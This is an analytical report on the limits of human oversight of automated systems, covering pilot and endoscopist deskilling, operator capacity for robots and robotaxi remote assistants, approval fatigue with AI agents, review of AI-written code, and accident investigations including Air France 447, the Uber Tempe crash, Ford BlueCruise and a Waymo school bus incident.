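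The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. All 16 pilots remarked on a faulty altimeter, but 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were working. In another test, the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors, a fault like the one that began the loss of Air France 447. Fifteen pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times. The pilots had most of their trouble with cross-checking, working out the cause and choosing a response, and rarely with noticing that something was wrong.

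These results do not show how much skill the pilots had lost. Nobody had tested them before they moved to automated aircraft, and the study had no comparison group of pilots flying without automation. Three of the 16 did not report much early training in dealing with puzzling instruments, so some of the weakness may not be lost skill. Pilots who sometimes practised instrument failures at their airline did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that these pilots practise a few familiar failures and may not learn how to diagnose an unfamiliar one.

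About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed test, with a correlation of 0.76. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following the flight while the automation is on gradually lose their thinking skills. That is plausible, but pilots prone to daydreaming might make more mistakes on the day even if their skills had not declined. With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

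The finding that hand skills last also has limits. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots with very different levels of practice and training fly a simulated approach and landing using only basic instruments. Practice and training had a significant effect on how well they flew. Hand skills probably fade more slowly than thinking skills, but pilots cannot neglect them indefinitely. Casner and colleagues warned that their own result depends on pilots having first mastered these skills, and may not hold if airlines change how they train pilots.

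People who learn their work alongside automation may develop less skill to fall back on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself. It raises the concern that people who use agents for unfamiliar work will never develop the expertise to supervise them. This is a position paper, and much of its case extends older research on automation to a new technology. But the concern is reasonable, and measuring how much skill existing experts lose would not reveal the problem.

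### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied what happens when doctors who regularly use such a system have to work without it.

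Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced the same AI system in late 2021. The AI was then on some days and off on others, according to a random schedule. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction so that doctors could get used to the system.

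Before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma or cancer were 31% lower. Detection fell at all four centres and for most doctors, though four doctors improved. A comment published alongside the paper, quoted in a Scimex press release, called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

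The drop was probably not pure chance, but it is weak evidence of lost skill. The random schedule only decided who got AI after its introduction, so it did not make the patients before and after comparable, and the study had no centres without AI for comparison. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the analysis rose from 795 before the introduction of AI to 1,382 after it, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of the inspection.

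The patients' median age also fell, from 62 in the first period to 59 in the second, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. The statistical adjustment for age used only those two groups, so it may not capture all of the difference. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised detection. For more than a third of patients, the records did not include the reason for the examination.

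The results on AI days add to the uncertainty. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using AI, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it arrived. The difference from the earlier period was not statistically significant after adjustment. The doctors could have become worse, with the AI only partly making up for it, or the AI could have helped by a normal amount while the later patients had fewer adenomas or everyone was in more of a hurry.

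Skills built up over decades are also unlikely to fade in three months. The analysis includes about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor in the second period, although they will have done others that it left out. To rule out an unrelated trend, Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time, but that argument also counts against deskilling. Their own explanation is mostly that doctors came to rely on the AI and were less motivated, focused and responsible without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during AI-assisted colonoscopy, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Both results fit a change in attention better than a loss of ability.

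Other results in the paper are less alarming than the main one. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the biggest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that rates may simply have returned to normal after an unusually good few months. None of this rules out a harmful effect. If there is one, trials comparing doctors with and without AI would have exaggerated AI's benefit, because the doctors working without it were no longer at their normal standard.

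Later work suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study of computer-aided colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, treats that study as a reassuring sign that doctors who use the technology keep learning. Both results could be right if the effect depends on how long doctors have used AI or how they use it, but nobody has shown that it does.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work through periods with and without AI in different orders. That would separate the effect of the AI from changes in patients and workload. It would take a further test to tell whether doctors had lost skill or were only paying less attention. If they knew they were being tested, a loss of skill should still show up, but a lapse of attention might disappear. The difference matters because a doctor who has lost skill needs manual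 practice, while one who has merely relaxed may only need to know that the AI is off and that the result counts.

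## How much can one person oversee?

Most of the pilots, drivers and doctors described so far had one machine to look after. Companies that run many automated systems want each person to look after many, because a driverless taxi with its own full-time overseer saves little on wages. Oversight capacity is the number of systems, alarms or decisions that one person can oversee effectively. Even an alert and skilled operator who is given more than that misses things for lack of time.

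A person's capacity for oversight can run out because too many systems need help, because events move too fast, or because there is too much to check or the checking is too hard. A remote assistant for robotaxis mostly faces the first limit. A driver whose car hands over control two seconds before a crash faces the second, even though she is overseeing only one car. A programmer who has to review 5,000 lines of AI-written code in one morning faces the third.

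### Counting robots

The first limit is the number of robots one person can supervise at once, which researchers call fan-out. A simple estimate of it depends on how long a robot can work alone before it needs attention (neglect time) and how long the person then spends on it (interaction time).

Suppose a warehouse robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes the operator can help nine other robots for a minute each, which makes ten robots in all. In general:

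number of robots = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

This is a ceiling because it assumes the robots need help in strict rotation and the operator switches between them instantly. In practice, the operator has to work out where each robot is and what has happened to it. If that takes 30 seconds, each robot occupies the operator for a minute and a half, and the ceiling drops from ten robots to seven.

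Robots also need help at irregular times, so the table uses a standard queueing model. In this model, the time a robot works alone and the time the operator spends helping it vary at random, but still average nine minutes and one minute.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 5 minutes 18 seconds |

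With ten robots, the operator is idle about a sixth of the time, yet a robot waits an average of two minutes for one minute of help. The operator cannot save idle time for when three robots need help at once. Adding five more robots to fill the idle time would more than double the wait.

The model also assumes that the robots need help independently of one another. If a network fault stops all ten at once, the last one waits about nine minutes, even if the operator was coping well beforehand. Records from ordinary days include few simultaneous stops, so they are of little use in predicting such delays.

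### Seventy assistants and 3,000 cars

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to advise vehicles that otherwise control themselves. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which works out to about 43 vehicles per assistant.

Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. Assuming each one takes 30 seconds, an assistant would be fully occupied if each vehicle asked for help about every 21 minutes (42 other vehicles at 30 seconds each). At ten seconds, that would be every seven minutes.

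This probably leaves a comfortable margin on an ordinary day. Seventy people working without pause at 30 seconds per request could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, so its cars would have to send three or four requests per ride to use all of that capacity. The margin is presumably smaller when demand is high, such as on a Saturday evening.

Waymo's assistants also take requests from a shared pool, which shortens waits. In the same kind of model, a car would wait more than two minutes on average if each assistant had 43 cars of their own and was busy 90% of the time, but only a second or two if 70 equally busy assistants shared all 3,000 cars. The real pool is less flexible, because assistants can take only the kinds of request they have qualified for, and a specialist team in the US handles collisions and contact with the emergency services.

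Companies do not disclose how much of this capacity their cars use. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request remote help, and all seven refused to give a figure, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued in its letter to the senator that the raw number was not material, because the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers, and that requests per mile had fallen. Both points may be true, but the first is a reason to publish the number of requests that did need an answer, which Waymo also withheld. Another company, Motional, disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This shows that the mix of problems has changed, but not how many there are.

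Markey also asked how long a vehicle waits before a person starts handling its request. Most of the figures he got were instead for the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. Typical one-way times were roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 for those in the Philippines. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds, and Zoox gave one of 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

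The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the differences in these times as a serious risk. They would be if someone were steering the car remotely, but a quarter of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for advice. A long wait for an available assistant matters much more. Waymo said its average time from request to answer was "a matter of seconds" but did not give a worst case.

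Zoox gave the most useful answer about capacity. It monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. The last measure limits the size of the fleet to what the assistants can handle.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It also acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog that delayed answers and added to congestion.

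Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo was still withholding the number of stalled cars at a hearing on 9 January. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. According to that account, some lights had failed by noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

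Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count also includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic that had nothing to do with dark lights, so it overstates the effect of the backlog.

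By rough arithmetic, 829 cars could overwhelm 70 assistants. If every car had asked one question at once, the assistants could have answered them all in about six minutes, at 30 seconds each. But a car that gets through one dark junction soon reaches another. If each car asked a question every five and a half minutes, they would occupy all 70 assistants and leave nobody for Waymo's other cities. This estimate uses February's staffing, and the 829 cars were not necessarily all on the road at once, so the true threshold was probably somewhat different.

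A poorly managed queue can make the delays worse. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that companies may lack good systems for sorting and reassigning requests when their assistants have more than they can handle, and that delays could then spiral. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may release a car while the one blocking it is still waiting for help.

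The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of several city departments, records 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers between about 3 and 8 p.m. One lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes its busy staff left many more unrecorded. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service.

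SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the harm the cars did from the harm the power cut would have done anyway. The backlog also does not explain why firefighters found a Waymo in their way when they reached the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m. By Waymo's own account, requests did not rise above normal until more than two hours later.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has since set up an internal alert for surges in requests about dark signals. It can also tell its cars about a regional power cut so that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at junctions with dark signals, according to its director of product management (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

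This should work for power cuts by reducing the number of questions, which is usually cheaper than adding people. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, so the cars must now handle more dark junctions correctly without a human check. An earthquake or a flood would also raise different questions. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymos in one part of San Francisco, and that some ran out of power. This is evidence that robotaxis get into trouble at the same time, but not that the assistants were overloaded.

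San Francisco's supervisors doubted that Waymo had enough people for the next emergency. At a hearing in March 2026, the company replied that it analyses demand and can add assistants to match. The county's transportation authority reports that Waymo declined to give its ratio of assistants to vehicles (SFCTA, 2026), although the company had published both numbers two weeks earlier. The ratio matters less than how many extra assistants Waymo can deploy within minutes, because on 20 December it suspended service less than an hour after requests surged. Waymo's representative could not say how many people the company had added to handle surges.

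### Are people who only give advice supervisors?

Waymo disputes that its assistants supervise the cars at all. They answer specific questions rather than watch a vehicle or group of vehicles, and the car's software determines whether to follow their advice. On this view, the ratio of 3,000 cars to 70 assistants reveals little about safety.

Waymo is partly right. Nobody is trying to watch 43 cars at once, so these assistants do not face the long, uneventful watch that wears down a radar operator. The number of assistants also does not directly measure how often the cars crash. The car has to avoid collisions itself, because even one assistant per car would be too slow. At 30 mph a car travels about 67 metres in five seconds, which is little time for someone new to the scene to look at a camera view, understand it and respond.

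But this objection answers the worry about overstretched supervisors by conceding that nobody is supervising the driving. The assistants can help only when the car detects that it has a problem, so no one is alerted to a mistake that the car misses.

Safety may also depend on help that is called "advice". Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck's safety not be affected if nobody answers its request. The truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Smith would judge a vehicle by what it does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a state of minimal risk, he would class it at level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation, where a vehicle needs no human fallback within its operational limits. If it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably better classed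 at level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback.

Some of Waymo's cars waited at dark junctions in San Francisco until an assistant answered, so other road users depended on those assistants. One Waymo car acted on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a stopped school bus. Tesla's assistants may also drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort.

### Approving what an AI agent does

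People who use AI agents to write software or carry out other long tasks are supervisors, since the agent asks them to approve its actions and they answer for the result. The formula for robots applies to them too, but it allows them more agents if they review requests less carefully. Suppose an agent works for a minute before each request for permission, and the user needs 20 seconds to read the request properly. The user can then run four agents, but could run 31 by clicking "approve" after two seconds.

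Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. A company that counted only agents per person would record a rise in productivity, even though the number of agents each person can oversee effectively has, if anything, fallen.

Adding more prompts is therefore a poor remedy, and so is removing them if the user then doesn't know what the agent is doing. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of agents in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude that overseers must know enough about what the system can do, see enough of what it is doing, have meaningful control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. An approval prompt provides only the last of these, and a user without the other three has little basis for rejecting an action. Passi and Singh also point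 out that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

The third limit, on volume and difficulty, affects even people who review finished work at their own pace. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. To look for signs of this, they examined code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%.

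Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. But the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines reviewed fell to 46% of its early-2024 level for these changes, and to 36% for changes that did show signs of AI use. For the 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, though the fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

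Multiplying the growth in code by the fall in comments suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different sets of changes, but it is consistent with reviewers having no time to spare. Alternatively, AI-written code may be wordier or contain fewer small faults worth a comment, or reviewers may be leaving some of the checking to AI tools. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive of reduced attention, but it doesn't show that more mistakes got through.

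They propose that independent auditors check a sample of the work instead of all of it, asking the people responsible to explain each piece without help from AI. If a team did not properly understand a quarter of its work, a random sample of 17 pieces would have a 99% chance of including at least one that it did not understand. If the team failed to understand only one piece in 20, the auditors would need to sample 90 for the same chance. The scheme is untried, but it would fit within human capacity and could reveal that a team had lost track of what it was building. It would not reliably catch any particular bad change. If a mistake in a change could kill someone, a person would still have to check that change properly, or some other safeguard would have to stop the mistake.

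## How has oversight failed in aircraft and on the road?

Experiments can separate inattention from faded skill or overload, but accidents usually involve several of these at once, along with faulty equipment, poor training and company decisions. Investigators who have flight recorders, in-car cameras and company documents can often work out whether the people in charge failed to notice the problem, failed to understand it or had no time to act.

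### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight almost second by second in its final report.

The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the computers received conflicting readings. The autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat immediately said "I have the controls". Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said they had lost the airspeed readings. The co-pilots had noticed the problem and taken control about as quickly as could be expected.

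The aircraft was still flying normally, and the remedy was to hold a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings came back. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for at most 61. But the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed. In less than a minute it was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely, and it stalled.

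In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, and the one flying kept pulling up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but the crew never understood that they were stalling. The recordings end less than three minutes later.

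The cockpit made the problem harder to diagnose. The crew received no message that the measured speeds disagreed, and no instrument displayed the angle between the wings and the air. The computers rejected that angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

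As far as the BEA could find, each co-pilot had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in an A330 simulator only once, in an exercise set shortly after take-off, with no alarms. Neither had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. They seem more likely never to have learned the skill than to have lost it. A few years later, pilots in a simulator study by Casner and colleagues had similar trouble diagnosing instrument faults.

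The second co-pilot provided some oversight of the pilot flying. He saw that they were climbing and asked several times for a descent. The BEA calls his corrections imprecise but sufficient to manage the situation in the short term. He later took control for a moment, and the pilot flying took it back without a word. The pilot flying was also acting as the captain's relief, although he had 807 hours on this type of aircraft and the second co-pilot had 4,479. The captain had never clearly said who was in charge.

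The authorities had rated the danger of this failure on the assumption that pilots would steady the aircraft, quickly diagnose the loss of airspeed and find the right procedure. (The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes later exposed a similar assumption.) Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe, and the first aircraft had received the new model two days before the accident. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reviewed earlier cases of iced probes and decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

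### One pilot at the controls instead of two

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared the two arrangements in about two dozen situations, from bad weather to an engine failure. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, and concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that the proposed arrangement is as safe.

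Their first reason is that a pilot alone may collapse or become confused without anyone noticing. In a 1971 simulation, fellow pilots took an average of 90 seconds to spot a colleague's subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no instrument that can detect every form of it. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that might be far too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Fatigue is the second problem. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls. The pilots flying said they were bored throughout, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

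A sleeping pilot also takes time to become useful, because grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the experiments found it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period while a colleague dealt with an emergency, particularly if the captain had been asleep. Sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves people only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeper would have to wake, realise what had happened and put on a mask.

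A lone pilot also has nobody to check decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one participant chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the other pilot came back. The last reason is that a lone pilot may need the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits, and the proposed solo periods last two to two and a half hours.

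The study did not show that the arrangement is equally safe, but it also did not find that it is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they plan to install, so the study could not judge how well those would work. One simulator experiment found that crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest period as without one. But it had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

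Today's flights do not always have two attentive pilots. European guidance allows one pilot to nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to recover.

Still, the reasons explain much of what a second pilot is for. A second pilot watches the other pilot as well as the aircraft, and already knows what has been happening when something goes wrong. A pilot asleep in a bunk can do neither. The evidence for having a second pilot seems strongest for incapacitation, because even a mediocre pilot can take over from one who has collapsed. It is weaker for cross-checking, since the wrong-airport case is a single example, Air France 447 had two pilots awake, and Skitka's student pairs made as many errors as students working alone.

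EASA has accepted that cockpit technology must develop further before it considers single-pilot cruise. It plans to focus first on adding new systems, such as alertness monitoring, to two-pilot cockpits and seeing whether they improve safety.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each of its Arizona test cars from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

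The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, examined the crash. The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The times in the table come from Smart Cities Dive's summary of the investigation and DeepLearning.AI's account, *Blind Spot*. The distances are based on a steady 40 mph, about the car's speed just before the crash.

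| Time before impact | Distance at 40 mph | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 100 m | The system detected Herzberg, but not as a pedestrian |
| 1.5 s | 27 m | It planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 s | 21 m | It registered that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | It alerted the operator |

Between the first two events, the software kept switching its classification of Herzberg between vehicle and "other". Each change reset its record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

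The operator was looking down. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she told investigators soon after the crash that she had been watching the self-driving system's display and that neither of her phones was in use. Fortune reported that the investigators later concluded she had been watching a video on a mobile device. Her part of the failure was therefore that she didn't notice the danger. She grabbed the wheel when the alert came, but it left her only a fifth of a second, which was too short for anyone to do anything useful.

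In 5.6 seconds at 40 mph, a car covers more than twice the distance an alert driver needs to stop. Such a driver might still not have stopped in time, because the car's sensors may have detected Herzberg before a person could have seen her in the dark. But an attentive operator would have had a chance to brake or swerve well before the alert.

Uber had removed the safeguards that might have made up for an inattentive operator. Its developers had disabled their own system's emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically. They had also turned off Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which was incompatible with Uber's system, Streetsblog USA reports. Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan or separate safety division. The company acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' job was.

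Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. If that is right, better software could have saved her even with the same operator looking down. A working emergency brake or a second person in the car might also have saved her. The death was a failure of human oversight, but Uber had made one person's attention the last defence against faults it already knew about.

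### Tesla's and Ford's supervised systems

The Tempe operator was a paid employee on a test drive. Owners of partly automated cars also have to supervise the automation, but without training or an employer. After trying Autopilot in 2016, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted in an email that he had missed motorway exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls".

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, later examined nearly a thousand Autopilot crashes. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made warnings more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly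 failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation, which covered the update.

In October 2025 NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas equipped with "Full Self-Driving", which requires constant supervision despite its name. The inquiry concerns how the cars behave as well as whether drivers are watching. Cars using the system had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news report.

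Reports of deaths have continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed a school board member. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal filings. Both reports lack key details because the published records are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system made a mistake, the driver failed to correct one, or something else went wrong.

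A report that a driving system was engaged can be misleading, because the driver may have overridden it. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a resident, and the driver told sheriff's deputies that an automated driving assistance system had been in use (TechSpot, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). A month later the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). NHTSA was still investigating the crash in July (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

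Two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise left much better evidence. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both.

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. He spent much of the remaining time looking at the central screen, where he was probably following directions to a charging station.

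The camera system nevertheless rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. It issued a warning only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore watch the road about 4% of the time and never get a warning.

Ford had designed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and make the car brake unnecessarily. The emergency braking was switched on, but Ford said it would not expect the system to detect a stationary car in such conditions with enough confidence to brake. The driver was the main remaining safeguard against this hazard, and the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

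A week later in Philadelphia, another Ford in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Its driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone. The driver-monitoring camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. That seems well supported in San Antonio, where the driver was sober as far as anyone knows and the recordings show where he was looking. BlueCruise's role in the Philadelphia crash is much less clear, since drunk drivers also speed into stopped cars without automation. But it did allow the driver to go 27 mph over the limit with her hands off the wheel.

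In both cases, the driver directly ahead had seen the stopped vehicles and swerved around them, although the Philadelphia driver then lost control and hit the barriers. Attentive drivers could evidently avoid the first impact. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Ford drivers, because the car ahead may have hidden the stopped vehicles from them until it swerved.

The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, asked NHTSA to set standards for driver monitoring and asked Ford to make its system count repeated short distractions. Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously, but pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because equipment that worked as designed still let the driver look away. NHTSA's defects office has opened its own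 investigation, WardsAuto reports.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Sometimes the machine is cautious and a person overrules it. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic to wait. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the first vehicle to stop was an empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way.

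The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The assistant did not have to notice anything, since the car's system had sent the question, and no emergency required a quick answer. The assistant misunderstood the scene, and the preliminary report does not explain why. The assistant may have had a poor view or given the question too little time. The wording may also have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether this is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a "No" does not show which one the assistant was answering.

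Letting one assistant's wrong answer cancel a correct stop was also a design mistake. Waymo says that its cars decide for themselves whether to follow advice, but this car followed it when an error could kill a child. The car could have waited until the bus's stop arms folded away, or asked a second assistant.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off, but the Austin school district had already reported several such incidents involving Waymo since the start of the school year. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December, a month before this incident, and another incident followed two days later. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record on this offence may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off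 the road during school bus hours, and the company refused.

Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take one to two years. Until it appears, it remains unclear what caused the wrong answer or how many of the other incidents involved an assistant.

### What an accident can prove

A single accident can disprove a claim that a safeguard will work. The San Antonio crash shows that Ford's monitor could rate a driver as attentive when he was hardly looking at the road, and no number of safe journeys would change that. An accident can also reveal how a failure happens, for example when a stall warning stops as the stall gets worse.

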